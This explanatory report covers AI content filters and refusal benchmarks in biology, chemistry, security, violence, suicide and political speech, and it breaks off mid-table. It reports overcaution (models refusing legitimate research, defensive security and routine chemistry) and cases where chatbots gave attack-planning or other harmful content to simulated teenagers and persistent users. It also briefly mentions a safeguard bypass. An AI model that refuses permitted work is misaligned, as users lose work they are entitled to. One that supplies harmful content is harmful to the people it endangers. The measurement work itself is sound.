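Anthropic matches its filters to what each model can do, so an upgrade can bring new restrictions. Opus 5 doesn't redirect biology questions to another model, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so it has a stricter filter. A toxicologist who pays for Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5 will often get an answer from Opus 5 instead.

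The person asking can also affect the result. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic considers "a range of account trust signals" when it tries to reduce wrong blocks. This could help regular users with a legitimate record, but two people might send identical questions and get different treatment without knowing why.

### How many people the filters affect

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Independent testers reported higher figures. Artificial Analysis's figure was 8% of tasks, and Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35%.

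These figures are compatible because they come from different samples. Anthropic counted sessions on every subject, most of which probably had nothing to do with biology or security. If 40 of 1,000 sessions were about biology and the filter stopped all 40, it would affect only 4% of sessions but block everyone who asked about biology. The testers counted tasks from their own collections, which included far more science than ordinary users ask about.

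A session can also contain many requests, so the 5% figure isn't the share of requests that the filters stopped. It comes from early data, collected before Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity filter in July and loosened the biology filter in August. It is a reasonable guide to how rarely a typical user met the filters in June, but it is almost no help in estimating how often a nurse or a network administrator did.

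### Why apps and APIs gave different results

API users get a refusal by default because the classifier only blocks the request it flags, and other software has to send that request to a substitute model. Claude's apps include that software, but API users supply their own. Anthropic may have left the choice to developers because a firm that has tested its product with one model might not want another to answer, especially since Anthropic charges separately for the substitute's answer.

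The refusal can also be easy to miss. The API returns it with status code 200, which normally means a request succeeded, and gives the reason for stopping in a separate field. A program that checks only for errors could treat the refusal as an ordinary answer.

Vals AI's two sets of scores show how much this could affect independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 75.14% overall with the substituted answers and 74.92% without them. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removing those answers lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Neither ranking measures the model's knowledge of science well, since the first includes another model's answers and the second mostly reflects the filter.

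The apps weren't much easier to test. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had done the work. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. Its combined score was 22.0%, below GPT-5.5's 24.0%. By these numbers, Opus took part in only about 15% of tasks, so the 35% refusal rate reported for the same test probably measures something else.

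Anthropic's own results have the same problem. In most of its published tests of Fable 5.1, an Opus model completed the tasks that the safeguards interrupted, but on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, interrupted tasks scored zero. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* also notes that some newer models score below older ones from the same family on biology tests because their safeguards refuse risky tasks. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the newer models know less biology.

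The same uncertainty affects scientists who use these models. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises them to record the exact model, the time and any fallback to another model. Otherwise, they might credit one model with a result that came partly from another and be unable to reproduce it.

### Security defenders

People who protect computer systems need to know much of what attackers know. A company may not fix a flaw until the person who found it shows that an attacker could use it. An analyst cleaning up after a break-in has to work out what the malicious program did. Firms also hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. A filter that checks only the request may be unable to tell these people from criminals.

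The incident that led to Fable 5's suspension shows how hard it is to separate defensive work from offensive work. Anthropic said that the technique reported by Amazon's researchers gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Blocking that work on Fable 5 therefore made the model harder for defenders to use but did little to hinder attackers, who could use other models. This is Anthropic's own account, though, and the company had an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who tested the safeguards, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

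By early September, Anthropic had partly reversed this policy, letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Some of that fall came from allowing work that the old rules prohibited, so the classifier's accuracy may have improved by less than 60%. The announcement also doesn't include a starting figure, so a 60% fall could mean going from ten interventions per session to four, or from one every ten sessions to one every 25.

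Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before a reply begins, partly because those classifiers make the fewest false positives. It doesn't charge for requests that its cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage, so as of September 2026 that classifier apparently still made false positives more often than the others.

Users' complaints are consistent with this but prove little. PulseAugur, which summarises online posts with AI, describes a Reddit user who had long had Claude build software features and then secure them. The user reported that the safeguards had begun to stop Claude from securing code it had just written. The summary doesn't name the model, and one anonymous complaint can't show how common the problem is. If the complaint is accurate, a filter meant to improve security left that user with less secure software.

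### Access for verified professionals

If a company can't tell from a request whether someone is a defender or an attacker, it can check who is asking. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the cybersecurity safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for approved users. Since October 2026 the program has had three levels, which Anthropic describes in *Cyber Verification Program*.

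| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised high-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of expertise | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |
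| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

One of Anthropic's help pages still describes Opus 5.5 as outside the programme. The programme's own page includes it and lists more recent models, so that page is probably more reliable.

At all three levels, including Specialized Access, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. It also warns that approved users may still have permitted work refused or blocked.

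The entry level is fairly open. An independent researcher with a government photo ID can apply, and so can a volunteer who maintains free software. However, the programme requires a paid account, and Anthropic generally has to keep users' data to watch for misuse. That could rule out people whose clients don't allow their data to be kept, although some organisations are exempt.

Red Team Access is harder for newcomers to get. A penetration testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. Independent testers can't apply for this level, even if they do authorised penetration testing for a living. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm needs separate permission to use the models for its customers, and it can't yet offer a product that lets customers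 prompt the models directly.

Some applicants may fail verification for reasons they can't change. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These precautions against misuse are sensible, but they can exclude honest defenders because of where those defenders work or who their clients are.

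Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. It gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards for research and development, but keeps the other safeguards. Anthropic developed it with the US government, and it was still invitation-only on September 5, three months after Fable 5's launch. By November, Anthropic had expanded the programme and was inviting organisations to apply. A student or amateur biologist who doesn't belong to an organisation would probably have to use the substitute model.

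OpenAI has a programme for security work called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who has enrolled in it, describes it as similar to Anthropic's in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. The two companies verify users separately, so a defender who wants to use both firms' models has to apply twice, and one assistant could treat them as a professional while the other does not.

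Universities and other research institutions could take over some of this checking. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a system for biology modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. Institutions would vouch for their researchers and accept responsibility for vetting them, and software would screen the biological sequences a model produces. Longer-term monitoring would look for activity that didn't fit the researcher's stated purpose, because an identity check can't detect someone who begins with honest work and gradually turns to misuse. Vouching would probably spare many university biologists a separate application to each AI company, but it wouldn't help researchers without an institution to vouch for them.

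## Telling legitimate requests from dangerous ones

Most people who ask a chatbot about biology or computer security have never joined a verification programme, so the chatbot has little except their message to judge the request by. Its overall refusal rate doesn't show how well it tells dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 dangerous requests and 100 legitimate ones. One refuses all the dangerous requests and answers all the legitimate ones, while the other refuses 50 of each. Both have a refusal rate of 50%, but the second is no more likely to refuse a dangerous request than a legitimate one.

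Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic medicine, tells them apart:

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of legitimate requests refused

The first assistant gets 1 − 0 = 1 and the second gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. An assistant that refuses everything or answers everything also gets 0. A negative J means the assistant refuses legitimate requests more often than dangerous ones.

### The same task with a different protein

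Weidener and colleagues used J in RefusalBench in May 2026. They wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, for a total of 141 prompts. The versions describe the same kind of work on different proteins. The benign version uses a human protein with no biosecurity warning attached. The borderline version uses a protein from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens. The dual-use version uses a toxin, or a protein from an organism that is under special US controls or needs the highest level of containment. Since the task stays the same, any difference in refusals between versions should reflect the protein.

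The team sent each prompt five times to 19 models through their APIs, with a short system prompt that described the model as a computational biology research assistant. Three judge models labelled most of the replies. The table gives strict refusal rates, which leave out partial answers, for six of the models. J is the dual-use rate minus the benign rate.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | J |
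|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused more than any other model in the test, but it refused harmless work almost as often as risky work, so its high refusal rate is a poor measure of its safety. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate and first by J. GPT-5.5 refused borderline prompts less often than benign ones, which is hard to explain as caution.

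The team also wrote 15 control prompts that any model should refuse, because they openly aimed at harm and had no medical or defensive purpose. All six models in the table refused these at least 96% of the time. However, 11 of the 19 models fell short of the team's 95% standard, and Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. Those three also refused almost none of the benign prompts, but this is little evidence that they can tell benign requests from harmful ones, since they rarely refused either kind.

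#### The effect of the provider

Anthropic's four models refused 43.8% of the benign prompts, compared with 12.9% for everyone else's. On dual-use prompts, the figures were 100% and 25.2%. After allowing for the type of task and the level of risk, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high with an Anthropic model. (Odds compare refusals with other replies, so a refusal rate of 50% means odds of 1 and a rate of 20% means odds of 0.25.)

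The estimate of 21 is uncertain. Anthropic's models refused every dual-use prompt, which inflates the estimate, and without those prompts it falls to about 13. Models from one company also tend to behave alike, so Anthropic's four provide less information than four unrelated models would. When the team allowed for this, the plausible range for the main estimate was about 6 to 78. Anthropic's models clearly refused more than most, but how much more is uncertain. The team found no sign that a provider's country made a difference, though it tested only one European model.

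The effect probably comes more from Anthropic's filters than from its models. Most of the Anthropic refusals were API blocks, and 99.8% of them carried the same reason, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues treat this uniformity as a sign of filtering, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because their method automatically gave filtered replies that label.

Refusal rates depended heavily on the type of task, even when the protein was harmless. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of the benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure but 83.6% of those about designing enzymes. They also refused every benign prompt about making proteins more stable, although the test had only three of these. The filter apparently reacted to the task as well as the protein. On borderline prompts, the models refused 35% of requests to write analysis software and all other requests.

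### If one request in 10,000 is dangerous

Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, unlike in a test with equal numbers of benign and dual-use prompts. Suppose a company receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and its chatbot refuses legitimate requests at the rate RefusalBench found for benign prompts and dangerous requests at the rate it found for dual-use prompts.

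| | Grok 4.20 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests refused | 29,997 | 332,967 |
| Dangerous requests stopped | 82 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests refused for each dangerous one stopped | 367 | 3,330 |

Even Grok 4.20, which had the best J in the study, would refuse hundreds of legitimate requests for every dangerous one it stopped. These ratios depend heavily on how rare dangerous requests are. If one request in 100 were dangerous, they would fall to about 4 for Grok and 33 for Opus.

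Opus refuses 302,970 more legitimate requests than Grok and stops about 18 more dangerous ones, or roughly 16,600 wrong refusals for each additional dangerous request stopped. If a researcher loses ten minutes to each wrong refusal, that adds up to about 2,800 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, for each additional dangerous request stopped. Opus, the stricter model, can still be the better choice if the harm is severe enough.

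Whether that much lost work is justified depends on what would happen if the model answered. Most of the dangerous answers would probably cause no harm, because the person would give up or fail. But suppose that one in 100,000 led to an outbreak that killed 100,000 people. Each dangerous answer would then cause one death on average, and most people would accept a year and a half of lost work to save a life. If only one answer in a billion led to such an outbreak, saving one life would mean losing about 15,000 years of work, and the stricter model would be very hard to defend. Nobody has a good estimate of this probability, so reasonable people can disagree about which of the two models is better.

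J weights the two refusal rates equally, which can hide this disagreement. When one request in 10,000 is dangerous, ranking models by J assumes that missing a dangerous request is 9,999 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one. Grok is the better choice at that ratio, but Opus becomes better above about 16,600, so a company that is very worried about a catastrophe could sensibly choose Opus despite its lower J.

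Some refusal patterns are worse than others no matter how harmful it would be to answer a dual-use prompt. Kimi K2.6 refused far more benign prompts than Opus 4.6 and slightly fewer dual-use ones. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and could not improve on dual-use prompts because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them.

A refusal also prevents less harm if the person can simply ask another model. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that models should refuse when they come from the general public. The most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of them. The researchers checked whether the replies contained what the prompt asked for, not whether it was correct, so some of those answers may have been useless.

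The harms and benefits of answering also vary from one request to another. For computer security, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighing how much an answer would help an attack, how much it would help defenders, how technically complex the request is, and how often legitimate users are likely to make it. A company could then let its chatbot answer an alarming-sounding question if thousands of administrators ask it and the answer would barely help a criminal. This is more sensible than applying one base rate to a whole subject, though someone still has to estimate each factor.

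### Which prompts should a model refuse?

The calculation above counts RefusalBench's dual-use prompts as dangerous, but they all have a legitimate research purpose. A scientist who designs a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on an antidote. Refusing that scientist isn't clearly right, and a model that answers may be responding correctly.

Weidener and colleagues therefore calculate J a second way, using the 15 control prompts in place of the dual-use ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922, moving it from eighth place to second. It recognised open requests for harm but seldom refused research on dangerous proteins, so how well it ranks depends on whether it should have refused that research.

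The paper uses the dual-use version of J as its main measure, but on their public leaderboard Weidener and colleagues rank models by the control version and call it the paper's headline metric. A reader could therefore find a J of either 0.30 or 0.42 for GPT-5.5. The dual-use version penalises models for helping with legitimate research, while the control version relies on only 15 prompts, all of them openly harmful. A model could do well on those prompts and still miss a dangerous request from someone who hides their purpose.

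Partial answers make Gemini's result even harder to interpret. Gemini fully answered 16.2% of the dual-use prompts, the same share as Grok. Grok refused nearly all the rest, while Gemini mostly gave partial answers, which don't count as refusals. The team didn't assess what those answers left out. Gemini was about as careful as Grok and more helpful if they omitted the dangerous parts, but much less careful if they omitted only something trivial.

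The paper also defines its main refusal rate inconsistently. The methods section counts direct refusals and non-responses, the results section counts direct and indirect refusals, and a supplement counts all three. The choice hardly changes the average across all replies, but it matters more for some models. Gemini's dual-use refusal rate would be 9.0% instead of 17.0% under the definition in the methods section. DeepSeek R1's benign refusal rate is 11.9% in the supplement but 0.4% in the main table, presumably because the judges often labelled its replies as non-responses.

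Grok's lead over Opus 4.6 may also be partly due to chance. The study has only 47 prompts at each level of risk, and repeating a prompt five times adds little information if the model usually responds the same way. If we treat each prompt as a single observation, the margin of error on the difference between the two models is about 0.18, which is larger than the difference of 0.12. The gap between Grok and Kimi is far too wide to be explained by chance.

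All five authors work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a scientific AI company, and mention having had routine tasks flatly refused, so they may have been more alert to over-refusal than to missed dangers. They published their main prompts, labels and code, so others can check most of the results, but they withheld the control prompts for safety reasons.

The results apply to APIs, not to apps that switch to another model when a request is blocked. Companies have also released newer versions of the models in the table and changed their filters, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in August.

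The leaderboard includes three models the team tested later. Claude Opus 4.8, tested on 29 May 2026, refused 57% of the benign prompts and all of the dual-use ones. Its J of 0.43 was better than Opus 4.7's but worse than Opus 4.6's. MiniMax M3, from another Chinese company, refused 21% of the benign prompts, up from 6% for its predecessor. The team replaced two of the three original judges, which were no longer available, so small differences between the old and new results may come from the change in judges.

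### Other tests in biology

BioTIER is a useful check because its authors are on the other side of the debate and work mainly at SecureBio, an organisation concerned with preventing the misuse of biology. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts by hand, including 144 harmless ones that a model should always answer. Many of the harmless prompts ask for general or well-known information about risky subjects. The team ran each prompt ten times per model.

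The last column of the table below comes from the first BioTIER runs of these models. Marshall and colleagues didn't calculate J, and for most models they give only a range for the results on harmless prompts, so most of the values are approximate.

| Model | RefusalBench, dual-use version | RefusalBench, control version | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.76–0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80–0.84 |
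| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.04 | 0.09 | Below 0.30 |

On BioTIER, Opus 4.6 does better than Grok, and Opus 4.7 comes close to it, probably because most of BioTIER's harmless prompts are easier to recognise as harmless than a request for detailed protein-design work. Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of BioTIER's harmless prompts, compared with 77% of RefusalBench's. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts, and the main exceptions were Claude models.

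Kimi's results are much harder to reconcile. It refused about 95% of the dual-use prompts in RefusalBench but less than 30% of the prompts it should have refused in BioTIER, where it also answered nearly all the harmless ones. The wording of the prompts could explain some of this, but such a large gap suggests the two teams weren't testing quite the same system. For example, RefusalBench may have accessed Kimi through a route with an extra filter, so its high refusal rate may not hold for people who access the model another way.

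The errors of the strictest Claude models clustered near the line between safe and dangerous. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes them as judgement calls, which a clearer definition of dangerous knowledge could reduce. A single topic, which the researchers don't name, accounted for more than 40% of the prompts that the four strictest models should have refused but answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic.

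A model can also refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again in July, its refusal rate on the dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its results on the harmless prompts had hardly changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives another example. The Beam model refused 64.6% of the prompts it should have refused and responded properly to 97.2% of the harmless ones, for a J of about 0.62. It had the second-highest refusal rate of the 13 models compared, all of which handled at least 97% of the harmless prompts properly.

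BioTIER's "should refuse" label is also a policy choice. Of the 398 prompts in that group, 149 concern dual-use research that SecureBio would withhold from the general public but make available to verified scientists. A company that wanted to serve independent researchers could reasonably answer some of these prompts, which would lower its J.

#### When the danger is hidden

In the tests so far, the prompt itself usually shows what makes a request risky. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) instead hid the danger in attached data. It gave AI agents 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that looked ordinary but concealed a hazard. An agent might have to examine a file before it could detect the hazard.

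The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, so J would be negative for those combinations. Most of the refusals came from the companies' filters. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

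The test's design made this result likely. The routine tasks often contained words that sound dangerous, while the authors wrote the hazardous ones to avoid such words, so a filter that reacts mainly to wording would do worse than chance. The result does show that these filters can stop honest researchers who use plain language and miss someone who disguises a request, but J would probably be better on a random sample of real requests. Wintermute and colleagues also stress that their routine tasks aren't perfectly safe and that no single pattern of refusals is correct. A public chatbot and a service for verified scientists should probably behave differently.

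Better reasoning may help chatbots tell legitimate requests from dangerous ones. LatchBio, which helped create the test, later found that the current version of Grok 4.6 had the best combined score of any model it had tried. LatchBio attributes this mainly to the model's intelligence, whereas other models had relied more on filters. The combined score depends on how LatchBio weights each kind of error, so a different weighting might put another model first.

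### Chemistry and security

In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked newer models how to make 50 harmless compounds and 232 restricted or hazardous ones, including poisons, explosives, illegal drugs and substances banned in sport. The table gives the results with reasoning set to high, except for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which ran at its default setting. J is calculated from the published refusal rates.

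| Model | Harmless compounds refused | Restricted or hazardous compounds refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 85% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 64% | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39% | 94% | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 96% | 100% | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | About 0% | About 0 |

GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the benign protein-design prompts in RefusalBench but only 7% of the harmless compounds here. A model's J in one subject is evidently a poor predictor of its J in another. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost everything, much as Kimi did in RefusalBench.

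The team also asked each model 800 basic, harmless questions about molecules, such as what they weigh. Fable 5 refused 75 of them at its high reasoning setting.

The restricted group includes both chemical weapons and compounds whose only listed problem is that athletes can't use them. Opus 5 refused 66% of the requests about chemical weapons and none of those about substances banned in sport. Its low J therefore reflects both a worrying number of dangerous requests that it answered and some answers that many chemists would consider reasonable.

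The refusal rates also leave out replies that revealed some of the relevant chemistry before they ended in a refusal or a filter cut them off. These made up 22% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies about restricted compounds. Counting them as failures to refuse lowers its J from 0.63 to about 0.49.

Familiar names may help a model do well on this test. On a separate set of 201 designer drugs, many of them close relatives of controlled substances, GPT-5.5 was much less reliable, while Fable 5 still refused about 85%. The team suspects that GPT-5.5 recognised known substances more than it assessed risk. The team works for onepot AI, which uses language models to automate chemistry and so has a commercial interest in models that answer legitimate questions.

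*Defensive Refusal Bias* (J. Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so the study shows how often models refuse safe requests but not how often they answer dangerous ones. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates of 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. All three models date from 2024 and are now far out of date. The study counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, so a stricter definition would give lower rates.

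The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack, but none about reading system logs. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission to do the work, compared with 11.6% of requests that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention of permission from the first group and left the task unchanged, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to distrust claims of permission because attackers make them too.

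Campbell and colleagues had no requests from attackers, so they couldn't measure how often the models would refuse one. Llama refused the fewest defenders, but its J would still be close to zero if it also answered nearly every attacker.

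## How assistants differ on the same request

Someone who gets a refusal from one assistant will often get an answer from another. In RefusalBench, models ranged from refusing almost none of the harmless protein-design requests to refusing nearly all of them. Assistants differ just as widely on subjects such as violence, suicide and politics.

### Four chatbots and Canada's online safety bill

On 10 June 2026, the Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), which would legally require chatbot companies to protect users. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) of McGill University tested four popular chatbots in May and June 2026 against six of the seven harms the bill names: intimate images shared without consent, bullying of children, inducing children to harm themselves, fomenting hatred, inciting violence, and violent extremism. They left out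 the seventh, child sexual abuse material, because of its legal status.

Another AI model played a determined user who kept pressing for harmful content. It pursued ten goals, up to three times each in English and in French, so each system faced about 60 conversations. The team tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through their apps and APIs. Meta AI had no public API at the time, so the team tested only its app. A model from an outside company scored every reply, and a conversation counted as a failure only if the harmful content was both convincing and specific.

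| System | Conversations that ended in harmful content |
|---|---|
| Gemini, app | 67% |
| Gemini, API | 62% |
| ChatGPT, API | 62% |
| ChatGPT, app | 38% |
| Claude, app | About 7% (calculated) |
| Meta AI, app | 5% |
| Claude, API | 2% |

The figure for Claude's app comes from subtraction. Of the 420 conversations, 145 ended in harmful content. If each system had 60 conversations, the other six account for about 141 of the 145, which leaves about four for Claude's app.

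The four chatbots gave people very different levels of protection. Gemini usually supplied the harmful content, and ChatGPT's app did so in more than a third of conversations. Claude's model nearly always refused. Meta AI was about as resistant as Claude, but it used a filter that blocked the request before the model could answer. When the simulated user sought material that could induce a child to self-harm, Gemini's app and ChatGPT's API each produced usable content in two of six attempts. Claude refused every time, and Meta AI blocked the exchange.

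The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*, a policy memo on the same research, reports a fortyfold gap between products. That figure appears to compare Gemini's app with Claude's API. Most people use the apps, and the widest gap among those is about thirteenfold, between Gemini and Meta AI. The memo also describes Claude as refusing every version of the request, but at least one conversation through its API ended in harmful content.

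ChatGPT's app did better than its API, but the app's extra safeguards may not be the reason. The API test used a version of GPT-5.3, while the app mostly served a smaller version and sometimes the stronger GPT-5.5, so Steel and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the app. Language made little difference for most systems. The exception was Gemini's API, which produced harmful content in 77% of English conversations and 47% of French ones.

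These rates are for someone who keeps trying to get harmful content, so they are much higher than an ordinary user would encounter. The audit also didn't include legitimate requests, so it didn't measure whether the same safeguards would turn away worried parents. This omission matters especially for Claude, because the API test used a Haiku model, and Haiku 4.5 had the highest refusal rate when Jordan ran FalseReject. Some of Claude's resistance may come from a tendency to refuse that also affects people with good reasons to ask.

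### Simulated teenagers planning violence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with the broadcaster CNN in November and December 2025. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. They hinted to the chatbots that they were planning an attack, then asked for practical information.

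Kaun (2026), presenting the results for CCDH, reports that eight of the ten chatbots gave actionable information about weapons or possible targets in more than half of the tests. ASIS International reports that Perplexity did so in 100% of its replies and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

Claude was also the only chatbot that consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76% of its replies. The average for all ten was 12%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. If each chatbot gave about the same number of replies, the other nine averaged about 5%. A chatbot can refuse without discouraging violence, and for a real teenager planning an attack, discouragement may matter more than refusal.

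Much of the information was not dangerous by itself. A parent might want the layout of a school, and a hunter might ask where to buy a rifle. The test therefore measured whether a chatbot connected a request with earlier signs of violent intent, not whether it recognised a dangerous subject. Kaun presents no results for the same questions from users who gave no such signs.

Meta AI looks extremely unsafe in the CCDH test and very safe in the McGill audit six months later. Meta may have improved its product in between, but the tests also measured different things. CCDH counted practical information that might help an attacker, much of it ordinary in other circumstances, whereas the McGill judge looked for content that was harmful in itself. A filter that recognises openly harmful content might still miss the kind of information CCDH counted. Claude did well in both tests, which is more convincing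 than a good result in only one.

Google objected that the researchers had tested an older version of Gemini, according to LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. All the general-purpose products have changed since then, but the problem seems to persist in some models. In newer research by Tech Against Terrorism, three in five models failed a terrorism safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

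### Questions about suicide

In the tests about violence, refusing was nearly always the right response. Questions about suicide are harder because a refusal can leave someone in distress with nobody else to ask.

Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organisation, led a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. Thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk, from very low to very high, according to how easily someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, collecting 9,000 replies.

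The chatbots did well at the extremes. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and none of the three chatbots directly answered a very-high-risk one. But they were not significantly less likely to answer low-, medium- or high-risk questions directly than very-low-risk ones, whereas a careful counsellor would presumably become gradually more guarded as the risk rose.

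A single rule works worst for medium-risk questions. Suppose someone asks how to help a friend who has talked about suicide. A refusal withholds advice that could keep the friend safe, but a long factual answer could also do harm if the chatbot never asks whether the friend is in immediate danger. In a good reply, the chatbot would give the advice, ask about the danger and explain how to reach a crisis service. A count of direct answers can't identify that reply because it records only whether the chatbot answered.

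In the RAND study, Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. In the McGill audit, however, Gemini was the most likely to produce harmful content and Claude was among the least likely. The models in the RAND study were much older, so Google and Anthropic may have changed their approach. An assistant may also decline simple questions about suicide but give in to a user who persists. In either case, Gemini's reluctance to answer in the RAND study would have been a very poor predictor of its safety in the McGill audit.

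CCDH later tested ChatGPT on suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse, after OpenAI introduced safe completion with GPT-5. Kaun reports that 53% of GPT-5's replies contained harmful content, compared with 43% for a GPT-4 model. OpenAI's own tests had found that safe completion made replies safer. Both results could be right, because the tests used different prompts and definitions of harm, and CCDH deliberately chose some of the most sensitive subjects. GPT-5 also offered to continue the conversation in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for the earlier model. Continuing could help a lonely teenager find support or lead to more harmful advice, depending on what the assistant offers.

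### Political criticism

Some requests carry little obvious danger but get different responses depending on who they are about. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a March 2026 test of ten models. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and its money comes from a trust that Meta funded.

The Board asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board sent all the requests in English from an internet address in Australia, where the criticism is legal. It used APIs with the cloud providers' optional safety filters turned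 off, so the results may differ from those in the companies' apps.

On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about places with restrictive laws. The Board counted a flyer or poem as a refusal if it praised its target or stayed neutral. Its report gives these results for eight of the models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
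|---|---|---|
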